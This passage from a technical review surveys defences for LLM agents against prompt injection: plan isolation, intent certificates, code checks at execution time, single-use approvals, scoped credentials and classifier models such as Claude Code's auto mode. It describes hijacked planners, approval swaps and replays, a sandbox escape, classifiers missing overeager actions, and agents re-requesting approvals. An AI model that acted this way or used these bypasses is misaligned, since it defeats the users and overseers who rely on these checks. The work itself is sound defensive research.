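Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, an ordinary planner carried out 152 of the attackers' goals and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks on, both figures fell to zero. These counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded 20 successes for the ordinary planner with checks and 3 for FIDES with checks. The team excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it permitted, and attacks that changed some text without changing the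 agent's course of action, so the zero counts mean only that no attack broke the policy. An injected email could still ruin a summary that the agent sends to the right person.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. This table gives the share of tasks that each planner completed when there was no attack:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
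| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the loss outside travel, where the policy already allowed many tools to act on untrusted data. GPT-4o caused part of the remaining gap because it often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose less.

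A better model won't be able to complete every task, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

One success in the tests was accidental. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the transaction's subject line, which was the most useful evidence, was hidden in a variable. Although every label was correct, the planner never looked at the subject line. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password.

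### Certificates that turn a request into limits

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, fix only the limits and let the planner choose its own steps within them. A gateway on the server reads the user's message, but no attachments, web pages or tool results, and issues a short-lived "intent certificate". It contains:

- a hash of the request, and identifiers that tie the certificate to one user and session
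- the kinds of action that the request allows and denies, such as reading, creating, deleting or exporting
- limits on which resources the agent may touch and how large the effect may be
- a confidence score, the amount of review required and an expiry time

The gateway first hides any tool that the certificate rules out. When the planner proposes a call to tool *t* with contents *x*, the gateway makes a cautious estimate *e* of its effect and requires that

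Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺, Class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅, *B*ᵣ(*x*) = 1 and *B*ₑ(*e*) = 1

Here *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the allowed and denied kinds of action, and *B*ᵣ and *B*ₑ are the tests for resources and effects. If a user asks for an entry of 23.50 and the planner proposes 2,350, the call fails the effect test. A call that passes may run at once, or the gateway may save it as a draft for a person to review.

Unlike the sample intent capsule from Adversa AI, this design compares the contents of a call with the limits. A certificate can only remove permissions the agent already has, so a bad one can't add any. But Zhu and Wang point out that a certificate confines the agent to the request only if it is based on a correct interpretation of that request.

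In their test of that interpretation, three open-weight models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of 55 requests, but the right resource limits in only 18% to 58%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked 86% of high-risk requests as safe to run immediately, so the gateway doesn't rely on the model's advice about review.

In the full system, 198 trials involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts and executed none of them. In 24 of these, the planner had inflated an amount and the certificate's limit was missing or too weak to catch it. In the toner example, a certificate that recorded "create an order" but left out the $400 could let a $4,000 order through as a draft. The other 16 were harmful requests that looked like requests to create an ordinary record.

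The system executed nothing unsafe, but this is less reassuring because it also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials. It turned 36 of them into drafts, and 67 failed because the planner's call was malformed. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the same records with stricter rules for reading the limits, the number of unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the number of legitimate drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. They wrote those rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may work less well on new cases.

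Even a perfect certificate would stop only one of the three attacks on the toner order, the extra action. The other two would pass because the request contains no address and $390 is under the limit. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their system also needs provenance tracking when an attacker changes details within the permitted range.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues define the kind of task that suits a fixed plan. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. If *D* is the set of possible starting states and *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task from state *d*, then some sequence must belong to every *S*(*d*):

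⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

"Send my last three emails to Ana" meets this definition, but "Do the tasks due today on my to-do list" doesn't, because the agent can't choose its tools until it has read the list. *APEX* (2026) objects to isolation in general because a design that keeps the planner away from the content can't express a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads. In Costa and colleagues' classification, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

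PRUDENTIA, a February 2026 successor to FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, gives its planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted data until it has to. It can then ask the user to endorse the data rather than approve each later action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once and the agent carries out all ten. In FIDES, reading the email would make the conversation untrusted, and each task would need its own approval.

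They also argue that earlier tests were unfair to strict designs. Those tests counted a task as failed if the policy blocked any step, but many commercial agents already ask for permission before every consequential step. Their own measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. With no approvals allowed (*k* = 0), PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and overall it needed as few as about half as many approvals.

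These tests contained no attacks and assumed the user would approve every request, so they don't show how often people would endorse a poisoned email. One mistaken endorsement could be worse than one mistaken approval, because the system would then treat the hidden instructions as trusted in every later step.

Zhu and Wang would issue a new certificate for each stage of a task. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate allows only reading. After the user picks a record, the gateway issues another that allows deleting only that record. For the toner, the agent could look up prices under a certificate that permits no purchases, and the worker could then confirm one order at $210 from a named supplier. This gives the executor exact values to check, but the worker has to come back to the task and notice if a price is wrong.

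Other systems let a model revise the limits during the task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes defences in which a separate model writes adaptive policies from the user's prompt, and *APEX* mentions one that updates its policy at run time. If the model that updates the limits has read the supplier's page, the attacker can try to influence the new ones.

Prices pose a related problem even when the plan never changes, because they have to come from outside sources. Under FIDES's rules, a policy that requires trusted arguments blocks any purchase based on a supplier's page, while a policy that allows untrusted arguments can't distinguish a real price from a planted one.

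### Whether executor checks are secondary

Schwarz (2025) argues in *Unvalidated Trust* that once a planner adopts an attacker's goal, safeguards at the executor are "secondary". The planner will produce a coherent plan for the new goal, and the executor will treat it as already approved and carry it out with the agent's privileges. In one of his scenarios, an agent that handles bug reports reads a poisoned report and inserts a backdoor into a login page. Schwarz measured many other weaknesses on three models, but his agent scenarios are theoretical and he reports no success rates for them.

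The FIDES results are a fairly direct test of the claim. Costa and colleagues ran the same ordinary planner with and without policy checks. The planner read all the untrusted content in both cases, so attackers could hijack it either way. The checks alone reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero, so they were clearly not a secondary part of the agent's security, though they also made it much less useful.

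One of Schwarz's conditions for the attack is an executor that has few independent checks and accepts the planner's authority. Many agents fit this description, including the one that created the forwarding rule. His recommendations include a policy engine that validates plans before execution, least privilege for each tool, and human approval for payments. All of these would still restrict the agent after its goal had changed.

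He is right that an executor can't make up for a corrupted plan if it checks actions against that same plan. FIDES assumes that the user's messages and the tools' descriptions are trustworthy, and ACE assumes the same of the request and the description of the environment. If the worker pastes a supplier's email into the request, the attacker's text reaches the planner before it sets any limits. A false address in the planner's memory could also get into the fixed plan, and the executor would then make sure the toner goes to that address.

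## Checks in code at the moment of execution

Limits on what an agent may do protect the user only if a program checks the exact call about to run against them. The executor is the last place to do this, after the planner has chosen the call and before the supplier or the mail service receives anything. Ordinary code can do the check in about a millisecond, and instructions on a web page cannot override it, but it can apply only the rules, numbers and lists that someone has written down.

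Developers sometimes put the rule in the planner's prompt instead, for example by telling the model to get approval before it spends money. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) calls such a rule "advisory", because the model may ignore it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing gave this kind of instruction to three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to rule on 150 proposed actions five times. They let through 78.1% of the dangerous actions. This is a harsh measure, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence that such rules are unreliable. Even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

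Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for the company's agent-governance toolkit, keeps language models out of the enforcement step because model-based guards add tens to hundreds of milliseconds of delay and their answers can vary.

### The check as an algorithm

Suppose the planner proposes the $210 toner order. Before the executor acts, it needs an approval, which is a signed record containing the digest of one exact action, an identifier and an expiry time. The approval may come from a person or from a gate, meaning ordinary code that applies the company's rules. The executor then does the following:

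1. **Parse the action.** Read the proposal as one operation from a fixed list, with typed arguments such as a supplier ID, a quantity, a price and an address.
2. **Recompute the digest.** Put the parsed action into a standard form and hash it, along with the contents of any file it will use.
3. **Verify the approval.** Check the signature, and check that the digest in the approval equals the new one.
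4. **Check that the approval is still good.** Confirm that it has not expired and that nobody has used it.
5. **Compare the action with the limits.** Check the operation and every argument.
6. **Execute.** Mark the approval as used, then run the parsed action and nothing else.
7. **Record.** Write the action, the approval and the outcome to a log that the planner can't edit.

If any of the first five steps fails, or the executor can't mark the approval as used, it refuses.

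Without parsing, the executor would receive commands as free text, and its rules would have to anticipate every way of writing the same command. The standard form in step 2 has a similar purpose, as it is meant to give two calls with the same effect the same digest. *Faramesh* (2026) lists consistent decisions on equivalent actions among the properties that today's agent software lacks. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such matching on 648 pairs of calls. Writing rules for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%, without matching any calls that had different effects.

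The executor must compute the digest itself, because a hijacked planner could attach the approved order's digest to a different order.

Step 3 stops the extra action, provided nobody approved a mail rule. It also stops an altered address if the change came after the approval. If the attacker's address was already in the order when the gate or the worker approved it, the digests match, and the executor has to rely on step 5, which catches the address only if the limits include the office's real one from the company's records. Step 5 also catches an approver's mistakes, such as a valid approval for a $4,000 order when the user's maximum was $400, but the $390 order passes all seven steps.

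OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard contains several of the same requirements. Its chapter *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action* calls for a gate that blocks payments and other high-risk actions until a person approves them. Each approval must apply to the exact parameters, the requester and the context, and must work only once. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that follows nearly the same order of steps and uses up the approval just before execution.

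### Why an error must end in refusal

Any of these steps can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a malformed argument or an unresponsive database. The executor must then either allow the action (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) specifies failing closed because an attacker may be able to cause errors on purpose. For example, if an overlong address crashes the address check and the executor fails open, an attacker can bypass the check by supplying one.

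Refusing can block legitimate work. For example, the office can't order toner while the approval database is down. It can also hide faults. A programming error in Jing's system made two parts of the gate crash every time, and the gate treated each crash as a refusal. This made the system look stricter, although those functions had stopped working. Failing closed also takes care to implement. Jing ran 32 tests with deliberately broken conditions, such as a missing policy file or a log that the gate couldn't write to, and the gate failed closed in 87.5% of them.

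### The separation-of-duties experiment

Jing published the fullest test of these checks in September 2026. The system has the planner, gate, executor and auditor described earlier. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the rules, 31 attacks on approvals, and the 32 broken conditions. Jing ran the cases on eight versions of the system. The table shows the five that are easiest to compare, with attack success measured on the 117 evasion attempts that could run.

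| Version | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that applies rules to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture, which also accepts typed actions | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a recheck of file contents before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes entirely from the sandbox. The gate judges what a command appears to do, while the sandbox restricts which files the resulting program can change, however the command was written. This difference matters because, as *AgentKernel* explains, a check on a tool's parameters can't control another program that the tool starts, but an operating system can. Reporting only the 7.7% would therefore credit the approval system with protection that any well-configured sandbox might provide.

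The 7.7% is a prediction, because Jing used a simplified model of the sandbox for the full benchmark. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since none of the five attacks predicted to succeed was among the five that did. Better evidence comes from 88 attacks that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that succeeded without it, and no attack succeeded only when the sandbox was present. One attack did escape the real sandbox and delete a file outside the permitted area.

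The sandbox also caused the false denials. The gate allowed changes in the agent's workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed them only in the current working directory, so it refused some tasks the gate had approved. Jing's first figure for false denials was 20.4%, or 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Five of those were harmless reads that the simplified model had treated as changes, which left six real denials, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Making the gate and the sandbox allow changes in the same places should remove some of these refusals.

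The results come from one Windows computer and mostly concern files and commands. A file sandbox would do little to protect the toner order, because a harmful purchase is a normal web request from a program that is allowed to make purchases.

### Swapping the content after approval

An early version of Jing's gate approved a description of the action, which named the file to run but didn't cover its contents. An attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to a digest of the file's contents, and none of the seven swaps worked after that. On the benchmark's 31 attacks on approvals, the executor's recheck raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

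The same mistake is easy to make with a purchase. If the worker approves "the toner order in cart 17", a hijacked planner can change the delivery address afterwards. The approval has to cover the cart's contents, including the address.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something changes between the check and the action. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first to study such flaws in language-model agents, using 66 realistic tasks. Its three countermeasures, which include rewriting prompts and monitoring for changes, together reduced the rate of these flaws only from 12% to 8%. Checking the exact content at the moment of use is a stronger remedy where the executor can do it.

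Approvals can also be too vague from the start. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published and fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a relevant fact had changed. These cases aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that binding an approval to the full action matters at least as much as guarding against later changes.

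A digest doesn't help when the action stays the same but the permission no longer holds. If a manager withdraws approval for the toner while the agent is filling in the order, the order's digest still matches. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. When someone withdrew the approval or changed a condition without telling the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 25 of 36 runs. When the agent received a notice, it went ahead in one. The runs without a notice are weak evidence about the model's judgment, because in some of them it had no way to discover the change.

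His remedy is for the service that makes the change to check the approval in the same step, with nothing able to happen in between. This is difficult when one company holds the approval and another provides the service, since the toner supplier can't look inside the office's approval system. In that case, the approval service can issue a short-lived reservation for one exact action, which the other service uses up as it performs that action. If a manager withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the action may still go through until the reservation expires.

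### Replays and repeated orders

At first, Jing's approvals could also be reused. The system blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts, and the flaw was easy to miss because each reused approval looked like an ordinary success. After Jing made approvals single-use, the system blocked every attempt. The executor now records the use itself, so a fault in a later clean-up step can't make an approval valid again. A separate prototype in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token.

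Two copies of the same order might reach the executor at almost the same moment. If the executor checks the approval for both copies before marking it as used, both will pass. Marking an approval as used therefore has to be a single operation that succeeds only once. A missing log record could also allow a replay in Jing's system, which consults the log to find out whether an approval has been used. The system lost 9.66% of its log records when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lock on the file stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

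Single-use approval tokens can work correctly and still allow a duplicate payment, even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the agent asks for approval again. Because the first token is spent, the system issues a new one, and the agent sends the money a second time.

In one experiment, agents from three families of models were given 282 high-risk actions, with the outcome made unclear in four different ways. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

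Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the user's decision instead of tracking only the token. The record identifies the confirmation, the exact action and the number of times it may happen. A repeated request leads back to the same record, however many tokens the agent asks for. Each permitted use then goes through three states:

Issued → Prepared → Committed

Before the executor contacts the supplier, it moves the record from "issued" to "prepared" and creates an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry. If the supplier's reply gets lost, the executor sends the order again with the same key. The supplier recognises the key and returns the earlier result without creating another order. The record becomes "committed" when a receipt with that key arrives.

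In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the program, this prevented every duplicate as long as the outside service honoured the key. If the toner supplier ignores such keys, the office can still limit how many purchases it authorises, but a retry after a lost reply may buy the toner twice, for $420. The added steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

*Agenra* (2026) uses up the permit before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This prevents a second attempt under the old approval, but the worker has to approve the order again whenever the supplier's site breaks down.

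Some legitimate tasks require using an approval several times. In *AGATE* (2026), an approval covers one exact request, expires at a set time and allows a limited number of uses. An operator can also authorise a kind of action in advance, with limits on each payment and on the total. The limit on the total matters for the toner because two $390 orders would each satisfy a $400 limit per payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user prohibited. An executor can't detect this by examining each action alone, so it needs some record of what has already happened.

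### Comparing the planner's claims with known facts

A hijacked planner can give a false purpose for a call, but some of its statements are specific enough for code to check. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the planner submits a form with each call. The form states the tool, the resource, the expected effect, the rules that permit the action, its risk level and any untrusted content the planner relied on. The planner can also include free text, but this can't help the action pass.

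The server compares the form with its own facts, such as the user's recorded request, the official description of the tool, the current policy and the proposed call. For a numerical limit, it requires that

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the request allows

If the planner's stated amount is $210 but its order is for $390, the first comparison fails and the server denies the call. If both amounts are $390, they match and fall within the request's $400 limit, so both comparisons pass.

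Each comparison leads to one of three results, and the strictest one wins:

Allow < Review < Deny

A contradiction on an important fact means denial. Uncertainty, an understated risk or a missing fact means review, so the server never treats missing information as a match. If *d*₀ is the result of the ordinary permission checks, *d*ₑ the result for the planner's claims and *d*ₓ the result of the controls on the action's effects, the final decision is

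*d* = max(*d*₀, *d*ₑ, *d*ₓ)

Taking the maximum ensures that a persuasive explanation can never turn a refusal into permission. If a person later approves an action that went to review, the server must fetch the facts again and repeat the decision, because the facts may have changed since the first check.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test cases and compared several versions of the check. Of the 96 cases with a serious contradiction, a version that accepted any written justification allowed 62.5%, one that required the form but didn't compare it with the facts allowed 57.3%, and one that compared the form only with the call allowed 36.5%. The full check denied all 96. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the server's independent facts, and a completed form does little without them.

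The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expected answers came from the same rules that the program follows. The system also created only drafts, so the tests didn't cover turning a reviewed draft into a real action. In a small trial based on the AgentDojo benchmark, the existing controls had already withheld permission for all 12 attacks, and the new check changed those results to outright denials. Language models also had trouble with the form. Four hosted models gave the expected result in 71 of 96 first attempts and in 66 of 96 after automatic feedback.

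### Who sets the permission level

*KAIJU* does not rely on the planner's claims. Its "intent" is the permission level of 0, 1 or 2 introduced earlier, which comes from a source such as a configuration file or a logged-in user. In their April 2026 paper, Cormac and Frank Guerin explain that the model must not set this level because it would then be approving its own actions, and a hijacked planner would request level 2.

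The executor lets tool *t* run with parameters *p* for user *u* only if

*t* ∈ *S*, *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(σ, *c*) and *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

*S* is the list of tools the policy permits. *I* is the impact of the call, which the tool's author sets at 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. σ is the intent level and *c* is an optional maximum for that tool. *C* is the answer from an outside clearance service, which could be the company's own permission system. If that service doesn't respond, the executor refuses the call. Separate parties control the tool list, the intent level, the impact ratings and the clearance service, so an attacker who corrupts one of them doesn't control the whole decision.

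A single number conveys little about what the user wants. Ordering toner and creating a mail rule are both writing operations, so a level of 1 permits both if the mail tool is on the list. To stop the mail rule, the office would need a maximum of 0 for the mail tool, a higher impact rating for mail forwarding, or a refusal from the clearance service. The level can also block an action the user requested. In the Guerins' example, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the executor refuses because deletion is a level 2 action.

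KAIJU also hides the reason for a refusal from the model, reporting only that a step failed. This stops a hijacked planner from using error messages to work out the limits, but it also gives an uncompromised planner no guidance on staying within them. In a test on 100 tasks under attack, Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed 9 with a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason to plan again. Secrecy is most useful when the rules match suspicious patterns that an attacker could avoid. It adds little to a rule that every order must go to the office's address, since knowing the rule doesn't help anyone break it.

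The Guerins timed KAIJU on 40 queries but report no attack tests, so the case for its security rests on the design.

### Credentials that limit the loss

All of these checks depend on correct facts. When Xu and colleagues deliberately gave a read-only label to tools that make changes, 97.1% of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action. A programming error or a second route to the same service could defeat the checks just as thoroughly. The remaining protection is the credential, because a service will refuse a request that the credential doesn't permit.

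Agents often hold far more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, all usable in every repository the user can access.

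Giving the agent a narrow token for each task would solve this, but the agent's needs can change partway through. An October 2026 proposal lets permissions expand and shrink. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more within an envelope its owner has set. A ceiling forbids some combinations of permissions altogether, such as reading private data and untrusted content in a session that can also publish. Extra permissions are leases that expire, and holding them uses up a budget. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws them all, whether or not the planner cooperates.

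The budget puts a limit on how much extra authority an agent can hold over a period. If *e*(*t*) is the power of the extra permissions at time *t*, *b* the budget at the start, *r* the rate at which it refills and Δ any additions the owner approves, then

∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* ≤ *b* + *r*(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + Δ, taken from *t*₀ to *t*₁

In their example, the budget starts at 600 and refills by 5 a minute, and write access to one repository has a power of 3, meaning it uses 3 a minute. With no other additions, total use over an hour can't exceed 900, which is enough to hold write access to five repositories throughout. In practice an agent would get less access, because each request uses more of the budget as the agent repeats requests or gets closer to a forbidden combination.

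As Parkinson and colleagues write, this bound "limits exposure rather than harm". In their simulated attack, a hijacked agent obtains read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, which is plenty of time to copy them. The ceiling is what stops the agent from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that irreversible actions either be forbidden by the ceiling or need approval every time. The proposal hasn't been tested on real agents, and it assumes that every credential the agent can reach comes from the same issuer.

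Money is easier to limit, because a card has a maximum in dollars. Suppose the office gives the executor a card that works for one charge of up to $400. If every other check fails, the most the office can lose on the card is

1 charge × $400 = $400

An ordinary company card with $10,000 available allows any number of charges until the money runs out, so the largest loss is $10,000, or 25 times as much. The difference appears only in some failures:

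| What goes wrong | $400 single-use card | Company card with $10,000 available |
|---|---|---|
| The planner buys the $390 toner | $180 overpaid | $180 overpaid |
| One $210 order goes to the attacker's address | $210 | $210 |
| The $400 limit on each order works, but approvals are reusable | $400 | $10,000, in 25 orders |
| Every check fails | $400 | $10,000 |

With the company card, reusable approvals are as costly as having no checks. If the card's limit renews each month, the loss can continue until someone notices. The single-use card prevents this only if the agent can't obtain another one. An executor with permission to create cards could get around the limit by creating another, just as Xu's agents obtained new tokens.

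The $400 limit also covers only the card. The executor still has the mailbox login and could create a forwarding rule that exposes the office's mail for months, including password reset messages for other accounts. To prevent this, the office would need to give the agent a mail credential that can read order confirmations but can't create rules.

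## Checks by a second language model

Code can enforce only the rules someone has written, and users rarely write rules. A worker might type "we're nearly out of toner, can you sort it out?", which gives the executor no supplier, price or operation to compare with an order. Code also can't work out whether an unexpected step, such as answering the supplier's question about the printer model, is part of the task. A language model can read the request and the proposed action and judge whether the action serves the request. Several designs therefore put a second model, the checker, between the planner and the executor to approve or refuse each action.

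*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specific request that still needs this kind of judgment. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change a scheduled payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The same file contains a planted instruction to redirect another scheduled payment, the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools would either permit both or block both. Nobody could have written a rule containing the figure 1,200 before the agent read the notice, but a model can recognise that the Spotify payment isn't rent.

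### Task Shield's test of relevance

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed an early checker that asks whether an action helps the user instead of whether it looks harmful. A language model extracts every instruction from the conversation, including any in tool results. It then gives each instruction or tool call *e* a score *c*(*e*, *t*) between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's goals *t*. The instruction passes if

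*c*(*e*, *t*₁) + *c*(*e*, *t*₂) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ) > 0

If the total is zero, Task Shield alerts the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. It also blocks the call if *e* is a tool call.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this check cut the success rate of the strongest of three attacks from 47.69% to 2.07%. Under that attack, the agent also completed 69.79% of the users' tasks, up from 50.08%, probably because it spent less effort on the attacker's tasks.

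The threshold of zero is lenient, because an order sent to the wrong address still contributes something to getting toner and so could pass. Task Shield also has to read tool results, because it can't judge a request such as "complete my to-do list tasks" without them. The checker therefore reads the same text that may have hijacked the planner, and in these tests the checker and planner were also the same model.

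### What the checker should see

A checker that reads the attacker's text or the planner's arguments can fall for them, while one that reads neither may lack the facts it needs. Each kind of information has its own risk:

| Information | What it helps the checker judge | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What the user authorised | It may be vague or incomplete |
| Proposed action | What is about to happen | A hijacked planner can put persuasive text in the arguments |
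| Planner's reasons | Why it chose this supplier, file or address | A hijacked planner can invent them |
| Tool results | Where a value came from and whether it is right | They may contain the injection |
| Facts supplied by trusted code | Details such as the office's address | Someone must have thought to supply them |

*SudoBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which the agent should do only if the memo is authentic. Without that information, the legitimate and malicious cases look identical to the model, and ten leading models handled both correctly only 5.8% of the time. When the benchmark supplied the missing information and blocked every call that the agent should have refused, the figure rose to 63%. The remaining failures were authorised actions that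 the models didn't complete.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post, describes a mode in which a language model, which the company calls a classifier, makes most of these decisions. File reads, searches and edits inside the project run without the classifier's approval, and the user can review and undo the edits. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

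The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes tool results because injected text usually enters through them. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask for this.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose or the tool results, so it can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against injection. When Anthropic tried including the prose and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Withholding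 the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
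|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" here means Claude tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second stage makes the system much less annoying, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

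In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In the toner example, if the worker had told the agent to "deal with the order emails", a classifier could have mistaken that for consent to the forwarding rule. In an extreme case from Jing's experiment in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, one model took the words "please execute this" alone as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation.

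When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the first agent hands over the task, while the user's request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the second agent finishes, in case that agent read something hostile, but this second check only adds a warning to the results.

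When the second model refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. This limits how long a hijacked planner can keep trying, although 20 attempts may be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Newer results for auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. In the study behind *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than paid testers did when shown the same commands.

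Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, ran a test that is more useful for deciding what a checker should see. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The classifier could use the extra context without reading the agent's prose or the web pages the agent had visited.

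Anthropic also decided that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence about the classifier, because just 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about checkers in general. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with a similar automatic reviewer in Codex, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released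 a newer version of that reviewer.

Sharma and colleagues point out that such success rates can mislead, because if the planner ignores an injection, the test doesn't show whether the checker would have allowed the harmful call. Their tool, Ajar, therefore presents the checker with calls that the task doesn't need, whether or not an agent proposed them. They found that two defences could allow almost the same amount of unnecessary authority but differ by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed.

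### The critic in Chrome

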